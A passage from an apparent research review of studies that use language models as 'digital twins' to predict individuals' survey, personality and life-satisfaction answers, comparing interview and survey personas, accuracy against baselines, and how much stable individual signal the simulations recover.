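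Scores of this quality could be useful to a researcher who wants to relate extraversion to something else in a large sample. They are much less useful for deciding something about Anna, because the average error of interview twins is only 0.08 points smaller than that of the sample mean. This is about a quarter of the possible improvement, taking the retest as the limit. Combined twins achieve about half of it.

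Rescaling the twins' scores wouldn't change this by much. With a correlation of 0.56, the best linear adjustment would only reduce the average error to about 0.54, again assuming normal distributions.

Simulations given a two-hour interview were hardly more accurate on extraversion than those given a short paragraph in which participants described themselves (average errors of 0.67 and 0.68). The same was true of openness (0.51 and 0.53). The instructions for the paragraph asked people to describe their personality, while the interview script did not. The interview was clearly better for neuroticism (0.62, compared with 0.75 for the paragraph).

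Interview twins also have larger errors than survey twins, although both reproduce equally well which of a person's traits are high and which are low. Park and colleagues found that the errors are larger because interview twins misjudge the overall level of a person's five scores more and exaggerate the differences between those scores. The median spread of an interview twin's scores is 1.10 times the person's own, compared with 0.93 times for survey twins.

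A likely reason is that an interview contains no ratings. When a survey twin predicts extraversion, its persona still includes the person's answers on the other four traits, on the same 1 to 5 scale. Those answers show whether the person tends to pick 5 or stay near the middle. This information makes the predicted scores more accurate without necessarily revealing anything about how extraverted the person is.

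### Answers stated and answers inferred

A twin can get an answer right because the person said it in the interview. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 read the full transcripts of 200 participants and decide, for each of the 150 GSS questions, whether the transcript stated the person's answer, implied it or did neither. On average, a transcript stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions and either stated or implied it for 41.4%.

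Some of the implied answers follow almost logically. For example, a participant who has been on disability for 17 years probably has no supervisor. Other answers require a looser inference, as when one woman called herself very liberal in almost all situations and the model used this to infer her view of the death penalty.

Interviewees stated or implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviours, but to only 26% of those about political attitudes. They stated a political attitude outright in only 2% of cases. This largely explains why interview twins do better on facts.

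To see how much retrieval and inference contribute, Park and colleagues removed questions from the test and recalculated the ratio of the twins' accuracy to people's own consistency, using the GPT-4o twins of 59 participants. In the full sample, this ratio had been about 0.12 higher for interview twins than for demographic twins. The difference was 0.095 without the 30 questions most often answered outright in the interviews, and 0.080 after they removed another 30 that the model could most often infer.

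The interview helps even on questions whose answers the transcript neither states nor clearly implies. On these questions, interview twins using Opus 5.5 are still 5 points more accurate than demographic twins. Park and colleagues leave the reason open. The model may form a general picture of the person's outlook and apply it to new questions. But the gain could also come from many hints combined, each too faint to count as implying an answer, or from a more precise guess at the person's social group.

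The interview twins capture one construct, political ideology, very well overall. Their answers about it have a rank correlation of 0.87 with participants' own, compared with 0.95 for the retest. The interview script gives people about five minutes to describe their political views, so the model has to infer very little. However, the twins rely too heavily on ideology, and their other attitudes are more closely related to it than real people's are.

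Personality is harder to infer from a transcript. For the 44 Big Five items, the transcripts contained an explicit self-rating in only 2.6% of cases, and an explicit or implied one in 53%. Coverage was highest for neuroticism (84%) and lowest for openness (29%). The correlations across people partly follow coverage, and the twins seem to do best on the trait that the interview happened to ask about. Park and colleagues list the correlations by trait only for GPT-4o, where neuroticism has the highest at 0.68, while openness is at 0.39 and agreeableness at 0.35.

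### Shortened and summarised transcripts

The length of the interview may matter less than its topics. Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of the questions and answers from each transcript and ran the simulations again. GSS accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the simulations kept about three quarters of their advantage over those based on demographic personas. The within-person Big Five correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

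A 24-minute interview might still not work as well, because random deletion leaves a few answers on each of many topics, whereas an interviewer who stopped after 24 minutes would have heard mostly a life story. The result is better evidence that long transcripts are repetitive. Someone's politics or money troubles tend to come up in several answers, and one mention is enough for the model.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the model relies on how people talk. They had GPT-4o condense each interview into bullet points, which removed most of the person's phrasing. Twins built from these summaries scored 68.7% on the GSS and 0.82 on the Big Five, almost the same as with the full transcript. The model seems to rely mainly on what people say about their lives. If a talkative or anxious manner of speaking carries further information about traits, the model uses little of it.

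Predicting from the facts does require a capable model, though. For comparison, Park and colleagues converted each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's overall meaning, and trained a conventional classifier on it. It reached 61.6%, slightly less than the same classifier given five demographic facts.

### Interviews about the trait itself

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Structured Interview for Large Language Model Simulation in Personality Research*, designed an interview around personality. A chatbot asked 357 students and working adults 32 open questions, which took 34 minutes on average. The questions are based on psychologist Dan McAdams's distinction between a person's broad traits, their goals and values, and the story they tell about their own life. For example, participants described an event that changed their life or a moment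 they were proud of. They also filled in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, and the model then answered the same questionnaire based on the transcript.

Wang and colleagues compared their correlations across people with those from the first version of the two-hour study. Both columns use GPT-4o:

| Trait | Two-hour life interview | 34-minute personality interview |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.45 | 0.64 |
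| Agreeableness | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Openness | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.51 |

An interview about a quarter as long did about as well on average. With samples of this size, only the difference in extraversion is clearly larger than chance would produce. The shorter interview did much better on that trait, which the longer script never asks about. The other differences are small and mean little, since the two studies also used different participants and questionnaires.

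The results for openness again show that ranking people more accurately doesn't guarantee better estimates of their scores. The personality interview gave a slightly higher correlation for openness than the life interview, but its average error was larger, at 0.80 compared with 0.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. With Llama 3, a Meta model with public weights, the error rose to 1.27.

Wang and colleagues also asked participants how often they helped coworkers or behaved badly at work, and had the model answer the same questions. Except for openness, the simulated traits were related to the simulated behaviour in the same directions as in the human data, but the relationships were often stronger. The researchers suspect that the model relies on idealized links between personality and behaviour from its training text.

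A much smaller study, *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* by Zhang, Liang and colleagues, also suggests that relevance matters. It used interviews of 15 to 25 minutes with 19 staff members of after-school programmes in the southeastern United States. The interviews covered physical activity, job satisfaction, stress and the children in their care. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then predicted each person's answers to 15 statements about why they exercise, such as feeling guilty when they don't.

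The models' answers matched the overall pattern of the staff's answers but varied less. Interview content improved the match more than demographic facts did, and an interview's relevance mattered more than its length. Predictions were less accurate for negatively worded statements. The finding that concerns latent constructs is that the simulated answers did not reproduce how the 15 items group into different kinds of motivation.

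With only 19 people, all of this is tentative. If Zhang and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.5 across their participants, the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.06 to 0.78. A sample that small also gives little evidence about how 15 items group together, even in humans.

### Filling in a questionnaire or rating the trait

In all three studies, the model fills in a questionnaire on the person's behalf. A researcher could instead ask it to read the transcript and rate the person's extraversion directly, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two procedures may differ less than they seem. Park and colleagues found that interview twins' answers on a scale agreed with one another more closely than the participants' own answers did, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.92 for the twins and 0.84 for the participants. The twins' trait scores also correlated 0.98 from one run to the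 next.

One would expect answers this consistent if the model formed a single estimate of how extraverted someone is and used it to answer all eight extraversion items. Averaging over items reduces the noise in people's answers, but it can't correct a mistaken estimate. If the model wrongly estimates that Anna is shy, it will probably answer every item as a shy person would, and the average of the eight answers will be as wrong as a single one.

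## Simulations built from survey records and tested on other questions

Survey twins could do well on the GSS test by matching the person's answers to similar questions. Researchers have to ask the twins about other subjects to find out whether they capture something more general.

### Twin-2K-500 and the mega-study

Twin-2K-500 suits this purpose because its records are long and include many trait questionnaires. Toubia and colleagues recruited 2,509 Americans through the survey platform Prolific in early 2025, surveyed them three times, a week apart, and retested them two weeks later. The 2,058 who completed all four rounds spent nearly two and a half hours on them. Each record contains 279 questions from 19 personality questionnaires, which measure 26 constructs, including the Big Five, anxiety, depression, empathy and the need for uniqueness. Another 85 questions test cognitive abilities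 such as numeracy, and 34 measure economic preferences such as patience.

In the first test, the twins' accuracy on the held-out questions was 0.72, or 88% of people's accuracy in repeating their own answers. That test didn't compare the twins with personas built only from demographics, so it couldn't show what the several hundred non-demographic answers added.

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (*Science Advances*, 2026), researchers invited the same people back for a "mega-study" of 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as creativity, privacy, luxury goods, hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation. Many of the materials were new, so the results were less likely to be in GPT-4.1's training text. The researchers gave the model each participant's full record, about 128,000 characters long, and compared its answers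 with the participant's answers to the same questions.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given the full record were not significantly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts (a difference of 0.002). The full record improved the correlation, which was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. But if the answers were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.197 would mean that the twins' answers correctly showed which of two random people scored higher only 56% of the time.

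Even this may be too generous, because some of the full twins' 0.197 may come from participants seeing different versions of a question, as in the sofa example. Those differences are how the model reached 0.080 without any information about the participants.

The twins' averages were off by 0.35 human standard deviations per outcome. The researchers estimate that surveying roughly ten randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate average. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

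Using other models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off. A summary a tenth as long as the full record, with trait scores in place of individual answers, worked about as well.

### When the ranking improves and the accuracy doesn't

Correlation and accuracy can change by different amounts. For one outcome, how strongly people felt a lack of control, using the full record instead of demographic facts alone raised the twins' correlation with participants from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

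*Funhouse Mirrors* explains this with an example like the shifted twins. Twins built from two people's full records put the two in the right order, but each twin's answer is still one point off. That is no closer than demographic twins that give the same answer for both people. The researchers conclude that full-record twins can rank people without capturing what each person feels.

The conclusion may be right, but this outcome is weak evidence for it. The twins' error fell from 0.108 to 0.093, or by 14%. If answers are normally distributed and a predictor is well scaled, raising its correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 reduces its error by about 16%. So the error fell nearly as much as one could expect from the higher correlation. The change looks small only because accuracy started at 0.892.

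The same calculation works for the mega-study as a whole. An increase in correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 should reduce the error by about 1%, raising accuracy from 0.746 to 0.748, which is what the researchers found. The exact match is partly luck, since the calculation lumps together 164 very different outcomes. The flat accuracy is therefore about what one should expect when the record improves the ranking so little, rather than a separate failure.

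One likely reason the record helped so much with lack of control is that it contains 21 questions about anxiety and 22 about depression, and people who are anxious or depressed often feel that they have little control. The record has nothing so closely related to an outcome such as attitudes to hiring algorithms.

### Individuation and stereotyping

In the mega-study, twins built from the full record were closer to a generic simulation, one with an empty persona, than to the people they were meant to simulate. If the full record matters, a twin should be closer to its person. As a share of the answer scale, the twins' average distance was 0.252 from the participants and 0.175 from the generic simulation. The journal's news release, carried in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, led with this finding.

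The full twins were even closer to the demographic twins, at 0.132. *Funhouse Mirrors* interprets this as stereotyping, in which the model relies on facts such as age and party and neglects the rest of the record.

These tests are harder to pass than they seem, because a person's answer contains noise and a generic simulation's answer contains very little. Suppose a twin knows everyone's exact stable level on an item with reliability $\rho$, and the generic simulation gives everyone the average. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of people's answers, the twin's typical distances are

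$$\text{from the average: } \sigma\sqrt{\rho} \qquad\qquad \text{from the person's answer: } \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The twin is closer to the person only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. On an item with a reliability of 29%, like the invented extraversion item at the start, even this ideal twin would not be closer. A better way to tell whether the record mattered is to check how often the twin matches the person when it differs from the generic answer.

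Park and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their own twins, using GSS questions and counting exact matches. Their demographic twins failed in the same way as the mega-study's twins, agreeing with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person only 61%. Twins given both the interview and the survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73%. When these twins gave a different answer from the generic simulation, they matched the person 67% of the time, while the generic answer would have matched at most a quarter of the time.

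The results on stereotyping are closer. Combined twins agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a demographic simulation of that person 69% of the time. Twins with only an interview or only survey answers agreed slightly more with the demographic simulation (72%) than with the person (69%). Part of that difference came from noise in people's answers. When Park and colleagues kept only the answers that participants had repeated two weeks later, both kinds of twin agreed more with the person, though only by 1.5 points.

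### Why the two studies disagree

The interview can't fully explain Park and colleagues' better result. Their survey twins, the ones most like those in the mega-study, were built without an interview and still agreed with the person 3 points more often than with the generic simulation.

Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, which is much newer than GPT-4.1, and the difference could matter. But the mega-study found no improvement from switching to newer models, and Park and colleagues found only a modest one when they replaced GPT-4o.

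The two studies also score agreement differently. An answer near the middle of the scale scores well on the mega-study's distance measure but not on Park and colleagues' exact-match measure. The difference could affect the results, but it's hard to say by how much without scoring the same answers both ways.

The questions are probably the most important difference. Park and colleagues' survey personas contain GSS answers, and the test consists of other GSS questions. Two findings from their study suggest that this similarity helps a lot. When they withheld the whole block of related questions from an older model, the survey twins lost most of their advantage. On economic games, which resemble nothing in the personas, even the combined twins were no more accurate than the demographic ones.

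The mega-study's data are public, so researchers could settle much of this by running Opus 5.5 on its 164 outcomes. If the correlation stayed near 0.2, the questions would probably be the reason it is low.

### Whose answers the twins predict best

The simulations in the mega-study were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The researchers call this representation bias and suspect that such people are better represented in the models' training text.

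Some of the difference may come from the people rather than the model. Park and colleagues found that the groups their twins predicted worst, people who hadn't finished high school and people with household incomes under $10,000, were also among those whose own answers changed most over two weeks. Between the best and worst education groups, the combined twins' accuracy differed by 2.7 points and participants' own consistency differed by 3.5. The demographic twins' accuracy differed by 6.9 points, which is too much for that difference in consistency to explain.

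The studies' results differ for moderates, who were among the easiest people to predict in the mega-study and the hardest for Park and colleagues' interview and combined twins. The scoring may again explain the difference, because moderates often choose answers near the middle, and a twin that does the same gets a good distance score even if it rarely picks the exact answer.

The mega-study's twins also differed from people in a consistent direction on some subjects. They were more likely than the people they simulated to believe that others are fair and can be trusted, and they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. A shift like this would make the twins' level of trust wrong for nearly everyone, but it would not necessarily change how people rank relative to one another on trust.

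### Dutch respondents before and after 2023

Panel studies survey the same people year after year, so researchers can test a persona on answers that differ from its source data in time as well as topic. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this with LISS, a panel of Dutch households. They built personas from answers given before 2023 and tested them on answers from 2023 or later.

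LISS regularly repeats core questionnaires on subjects such as health, politics and personality, and also runs one-off surveys on particular topics. To predict people's core answers, Jia and colleagues gave the models only those people's one-off survey answers and background facts. A model simulating someone's answers to the 2023 personality questionnaire was therefore not given that person's answers to it from earlier years. The researchers also tested the opposite direction, using core answers to predict one-off survey answers. Each test covered 500 people.

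On the core questionnaires, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the three models tested, matched 51.5% when given 34 background facts about each person, such as age, income and household. Adding a written profile of the person's survey history and the earlier answers most similar to the question raised this to 53.6%. Survey history also added only two or three points over the background facts alone for the other two models.

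These small gains are still informative about stability. An answer from before 2023 can help predict one from 2023 only if it reflects something that lasted, or if it contains information about the person's social group that is missing from the background facts. But Jia and colleagues didn't compare the twins with a baseline of guessing the most common answer, so we can't tell whether the twins did better.

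The simulated answers came closest to the human distribution on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. They were further off on personality, social integration and leisure. Jia and colleagues suggest that background facts reveal a lot about someone's household, while personality depends more on how people assess themselves. However, they compare only distributions and do not report a correlation across people.

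Whether a twin matched a person's answer depended mostly on the question. Jia and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which answers the twins would get right, and its most useful input was how much people's answers to the question varied, followed by the number of answer options. Twins did best on questions where most people agree and for respondents who usually give common answers. However, predicting someone's answer to a question where most people agree requires knowing very little about that person.

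Jia and colleagues also grouped respondents with similar answers, and did the same with the twins. They compared the two groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when groupings agree no more than chance and 1 when they are identical. On the core questionnaires, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and persona scored 0.011 or less. The other scored 0.133, with a large margin of error.

This apparent failure matters because researchers often use such groupings to identify types of people, but the lack of a human benchmark makes it less conclusive. Groupings of survey respondents can be unstable, and people's own retest answers might not reproduce them well either. In one of the two tests, agreement was close to zero for the whole sample but often between 0.4 and 0.6 when Jia and colleagues grouped women and men separately. Because agreement changes this much with the sample, it is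 not a good guide to whether the twins capture traits.

### German respondents and their circumstances

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, report much better results with the German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP). They took 949 questions from the 2023 data and set aside 183 at random for testing. The personas could contain up to 728 of the others, plus 38 basic demographic facts. They ran three models with public weights on 500 people and varied the amount of information, its format and whether the model reasoned before answering, which gave 60 setups.

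The headline figures, an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.590, come from different models. Google's Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, with a correlation of 0.502. Alibaba's Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, 0.590, with an accuracy of 76.7%. Qwen 3's correlation averaged 0.431 across its 20 setups.

These simulations used much of the information they received, unlike the mega-study's twins. In one setup, Qwen 3's accuracy was about 65% with an empty persona, 70.6% with demographic facts and 76.2% with the full persona. That is a gain of nearly 11 points over the empty persona, while the mega-study's full record added 1.4. Qwen 3's answers also varied about as much as people's.

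The test questions explain a good part of this. Only 3.8% of them, about seven, concern attitudes, values or personality. Most are about circumstances such as migration, housing, employment and income. Because Kinzinger and Hartmann split the questions at random between the persona and the test, the two usually cover the same topics. They removed near-duplicates, but a model can still infer a lot about someone's household income from their rent. *Synthetic Personalities* therefore mostly tests whether models can fill in missing facts about people's lives.

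Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that each SOEP question is more informative about the individual than a question in Twin-2K-500. Their experiments are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that longer personas help mainly because they are more likely to contain something closely related to the test question. The researchers expected the questions on which people's answers vary most to be the most informative, but adding questions at random worked just as well. They didn't test how relevant each persona question was to each test question.

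SOEP has followed people since 1984, but the study used hardly any of that history. The persona and the test both describe people as they were around 2023, so the correlation of 0.590 doesn't show whether the simulated answers reflect anything lasting about them.

All three models were less accurate when given a summary of each person's answers than when given the original questions and answers. Summaries lose the strength of a rating. For example, one participant answered "does not apply at all", the lowest of several options, to a statement about being annoyed when others take attention away from her. The summary said only that she does not react annoyed. But the correlation across people hardly changed, so the lost detail mattered more for estimating trait levels than for ranking people.

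### Ninety-one constructs

Most of these studies predict single answers. *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?* (Stojanov, 2026) compares scores on 91 psychological constructs, which are closer to traits. Stojanov had 177 people fill in a questionnaire and asked GPT-4o to fill it in for each of them, once from demographics alone and once with the person's Big Five scores added.

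Giving the model each person's Big Five traits made the simulated people much less alike but improved the correlation across people only modestly. Stojanov concludes that the simulations reproduce individual differences only to a modest degree.

In this design, the model receives a person's Big Five scores and predicts 91 other constructs from them. Even a perfect model couldn't predict these closely, because people with the same Big Five profile differ in many other ways. A conventional regression from the Big Five to each construct would show how much was possible. Without it, a modest correlation could mean either that the model used the scores poorly or that the scores contained little more information about the construct.

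### Life satisfaction and the comparison with regression

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), published in *PNAS* as *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, tested four models on World Values Survey answers from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models received facts about each person, such as income, health, employment, country and how much freedom the person felt they had, and predicted the person's life satisfaction on a ten-point scale.

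Ordinary regression had an average error of 1.37 points. The language models' errors ranged from 1.57 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 to 1.80 for Gemma 3. So the facts contained information about life satisfaction that the models didn't use.

The regression had an advantage because, unlike the models, it learned from other respondents' answers to the same question. But besides misjudging the average, all four models gave too little weight to income and perceived freedom and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three also predicted that education raises satisfaction considerably, when it makes little difference after accounting for income and similar factors. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models rely on what people write about happiness. These errors in weighting lead the models to rank people incorrectly, because they will underestimate the satisfaction of, for example,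 an unemployed person with a comfortable income.

The models also underestimated differences between countries. Among people with similar circumstances, average satisfaction varied by about three points across countries, but the models' predictions typically varied by one point or less. All methods, including regression, made their largest errors on the least satisfied people, whom well-being researchers may most want to find.

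These models were small even for 2025, and they received only a few facts about each person. Park and colleagues' results are more favorable to language models. They trained a conventional classifier to predict each of a person's GSS answers from their demographics and all their other survey answers. It reached 72.6% accuracy when trained on 841 other participants' answers to the question, and 69.8% with 200. Their survey twins scored 69.3% without any participants' answers to the question. The twins can therefore predict answers to a new question about as accurately as a classifier that first needs 200 people's answers to it.

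### Why correlations range from near 0 to about 0.6

The correlations in these studies come from very different tests:

| Simulation | Source of the persona | Test questions | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study, demographic facts | Earlier survey | 19 new studies | 0.15 |
| Mega-study, full record | Earlier survey | 19 new studies | 0.20 |
| Mega-study, full record | Earlier survey | Feeling a lack of control | 0.56 |
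| SOEP, demographic facts | Same data as the test | Mostly circumstances | 0.30 |
| SOEP, full persona | Same data as the test | Mostly circumstances | 0.59 |
| Park and colleagues, interview and survey | Same round as the test | GSS questions with ordered answers | 0.64 |

(Both SOEP figures are for the setup with the highest correlation.)

Most of the range is probably due to how close the test questions are in topic to the survey records. The mega-study's results support this, since the same model with the same records had a correlation of about 0.2 on average and 0.56 on lack of control. The choice of model made far less difference, and the highest average correlation for any model was 0.232.

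The kind of question matters too. In SOEP, demographic facts alone gave a correlation of 0.30, higher than the mega-study's twins achieved with their full records. It's easier to infer from someone's age and income whether they own a home than how they will feel about an advertisement. SOEP also includes refugees and recent migrants alongside lifelong residents, and over a fifth of the test questions are about migration and integration. People's answers to these questions differ greatly, and correlations are higher when people differ more.

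Some of the gap comes from how researchers calculate and select the figures. The SOEP correlation is the best of 60, while the mega-study's 0.197 comes from its default setup. Park and colleagues' 0.64 is a polychoric correlation, which is usually higher than an ordinary correlation between answers.

Noise in people's answers may also lower the mega-study's correlations more than the others, if reactions to unfamiliar material are less stable than facts about one's home. But noise alone can't explain the gap, because even if the reliability of the mega-study's outcomes were only 0.5, correcting for it would raise the correlation only from 0.197 to 0.28.

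A correlation near 0.6 is therefore possible when the persona contains something closely related to the question, but it isn't yet evidence that the model has captured a trait. The model could predict lack of control from anxiety because it estimated the person's general distress, or because it matched one question about worry with another. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by removing the most similar items from the persona step by step. If the model had estimated a trait, the correlation should fall slowly, because many of the remaining answers would still contain some information about that trait.

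None of these studies tests whether the twins capture what stays stable in a person over years. Stojanov and Pataranutaporn and colleagues predict answers from facts about the person from around the time they gave those answers, as Kinzinger and Hartmann do. The mega-study and LISS predict later answers, but each prediction is compared with a single answer, which reflects both the person's lasting level of a trait and their state at the time.

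LISS would allow a better test, since it repeats its personality questionnaire. Researchers could build twins from one-off surveys taken in a single year, then compare each twin's extraversion score with the person's own scores from that year and from several years before and after. A twin that had captured a trait should agree about equally well with all of them. If it had only reflected a passing mood, the agreement would peak in the year of the surveys.

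## How much of a person's stable answers the simulations recover

A low correlation across people can mean that twins contain little information about individuals, or that people answer so inconsistently that there is little to predict. Ahn and colleagues separated these explanations by reanalysing twins that other researchers had built for four public data sets. Two of these are Twin-2K-500 and the mega-study. The third is the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of US voters, for which they used the GPT-3 answers from Argyle and colleagues' silicon sample. The fourth, SocSci210, covers 210 social science studies and is the only one whose twins come from a fine-tuned model.

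### The parts of an answer

Ahn and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and split them into parts. In this invented example, Anna rates her agreement with four statements:

| | Item mean | Anna's answer | Deviation | Noise | Person signal | Person-by-item signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I start conversations with strangers | 50 | 75 | +25 | −5 | +10 | +20 |
| I keep quiet in groups | 50 | 35 | −15 | +5 | +10 | −30 |
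| Pesticides are risky | 60 | 85 | +25 | +10 | +10 | +5 |
| The rich should pay more tax | 65 | 70 | +5 | −10 | +10 | +5 |

Anna's deviation is the difference between her answer and the item mean. Part of it is noise, which would change if someone asked her again. The rest is stable signal, which has two parts of its own. The person signal is her average stable deviation over all the questions, so Anna tends to answer 10 points higher than other people whatever the question is. The person-by-item signal is what remains, and it differs from question to question. In symbols, person $p$'s answer to item $i$ is

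$$y_{pi} = \bar y_i + \theta_p + \gamma_{pi} + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

where $\bar y_i$ is the item mean, $\theta_p$ the person signal, $\gamma_{pi}$ the person-by-item signal and $\varepsilon_{pi}$ the noise.

In real data, researchers can't tell how much of a single answer is noise, but if many people answer the same questions twice, they can estimate how much the stable parts and the noise each contribute to the overall variance. This works because only the stable parts make the two rounds of answers resemble each other. Ahn and colleagues did this with Twin-2K-500, whose participants answered twice, typically about four weeks apart.

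### How well twins predict deviations

To measure how well twins distinguish people, Ahn and colleagues subtract the human item mean from both the person's answer and the twin's. They then correlate the results over all pairs of people and items and square the correlation. They call this de-meaned $R^2$:

$$R^2_{\text{de-meaned}} = \text{Corr}^2\big(y_{pi}-\bar y_i,\; \hat y_{pi}-\bar y_i\big)$$

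Knowing the item means doesn't raise this score, but squaring makes weak predictions look even weaker. For example, a de-meaned $R^2$ of 5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

| Data set and model | Accuracy of twins | Accuracy of item-mean baseline | De-meaned $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Mega-study, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
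| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

(The accuracy figures are comparable only within a row, because each data set has its own questions and scoring.)

The item-mean baseline, which predicts that a participant will give other people's average answer to each question, is more accurate than the twins in all four data sets. Its predictions also correlate more strongly with participants' answers across questions. In the mega-study, the mean correlation was 0.42 for the baseline and 0.35 for the participant's own twin.

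The personas may still be useful despite losing to the baseline, because the baseline uses the true item means, while the model has to estimate them. Its estimates correlate only 0.69 with the human means in Twin-2K-500 and 0.77 in the mega-study. Errors in these estimates also lower de-meaned $R^2$ slightly, because subtracting the human averages from the twins' answers leaves those errors in the twins' deviations. When Ahn and colleagues subtracted the twins' own averages instead, the mega-study's score rose from 4.4% to 5.7%.

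The small scores do reflect real information about the participants. Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the mega-study's twins to other participants in the same study 10,000 times. De-meaned $R^2$ averaged 0.002% and never exceeded 0.036%, compared with 4.4% for the correct pairing. But twins built from demographic facts alone scored 2.2%, so demographics can account for about half of the 4.4%.

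GPT-3, the oldest model, has the highest score because of the questions it was tested on. Its de-meaned $R^2$ on the ANES items was 21% for ideology and 19% for party identification, but 5% for political interest and 0.05% for patriotism. Ideology and party are closely related, so a model given one has strong evidence about the other.

### Signal and noise

The retest answers show that inconsistency is not the main reason for the low scores. In Twin-2K-500, 61.2% of the variance in deviations is stable signal. Ahn and colleagues then measured how much of it the twins recover, and how much people's own earlier answers recover:

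| | Share of variance | Recovered by people's earlier answers | Recovered by twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Person signal | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Noise | 38.8% | | |

Recovery is a squared correlation too. For the person-by-item signal, it is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\gamma,\hat\gamma)^2}{\text{Var}(\gamma)\,\text{Var}(\hat\gamma)}$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the corresponding part of the prediction. A recovery of 10% therefore means that the twins' question-specific deviations correlate about 0.32 with people's stable ones.

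People's earlier answers recover only 58% because those answers also contain noise. The shares in the table imply a recovery of about 59% (the person-by-item signal divided by the sum of that signal and the noise specific to each answer, which is 37.5% of the variance). A model that knew everyone's exact stable views would recover 100%.

The twins' de-meaned $R^2$ is 5.3%. People's two sets of answers correlate 0.612 after subtracting the item means, so a perfect predictor of their stable views would score 61.2%, since it couldn't predict the noise. Their own earlier answers would score about 37%.

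"Stable" here means stable over about four weeks, so it can reflect a month of low mood or people remembering their first answer. The simulations can't reliably infer either from the persona, so the true share of lasting views they recover may be somewhat higher than 10%.

Participants in the mega-study answered only once, so Ahn and colleagues assumed the stable share was the same as in Twin-2K-500. On that assumption, the twins recover 9% of the person-by-item signal. If answers to the mega-study's unfamiliar material were much noisier, with a retest correlation of 0.4, they would recover about 16%.

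The newer models in the mega-study also did no better on this measure. At default settings, GPT-5 had a de-meaned $R^2$ of 2.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 2.8%, compared with 3.1% for GPT-4.1. Ahn and colleagues did not score any predictions from Claude Opus 5.5, which Park and colleagues used.

### Policy questions and everything else

Recovery averages 10% but differs greatly between questions. The analysis covers 49 items from Twin-2K-500. Ten ask whether the participant supports a policy, such as a carbon tax or more deportations, and ten ask what percentage of the public supports the same policies. The other 29 come mostly from classic experiments on judgment. In one of these, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and rate how probable it is that she is a bank teller. Others ask how risky or beneficial participants consider things like pesticides and bicycles.

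Ahn and colleagues report the results for each set as percentages of the variance in that set's deviations:

| | Size of person-by-item signal | Recovered by people's earlier answers | Recovered by twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Estimated public support | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| Other 29 items | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

The twins recover about a quarter of the person-by-item signal in people's own policy views, about 4% in their estimates of public opinion, and less than 1% on the remaining items. Answers to the remaining items are noisier, but half of their variance is still stable, and people's own earlier answers recover about half of that stable variance.

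The twins' success with policies is unsurprising, because the personas state each participant's party and ideology. Still, it shows that twins can apply a person's general political outlook to specific questions, even when they misjudge the average answer. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) found that 74% of twins opposed more deportations, although about 45% of participants supported them.

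On some of the judgment questions, the model gives nearly the same verdict for everyone. In one experiment, participants evaluated a physician's decision to perform a risky operation, and rated it less favourably if they had read that the patient died. According to Toubia and colleagues, every twin called the decision correct, whether the patient lived or died. When the persona influences the answer so little, the twins' answers barely vary and can match almost none of the differences between people.

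### Two verdicts on the same participants

The decomposition also explains why two tests of twins built from the same people's records reached opposite conclusions. The favourable one was the first test by Toubia and colleagues, in which the twins achieved 88% of retest accuracy. They compared the twins only with random guessing, which was 59% accurate, and took the improvement as evidence that personalization is valuable.

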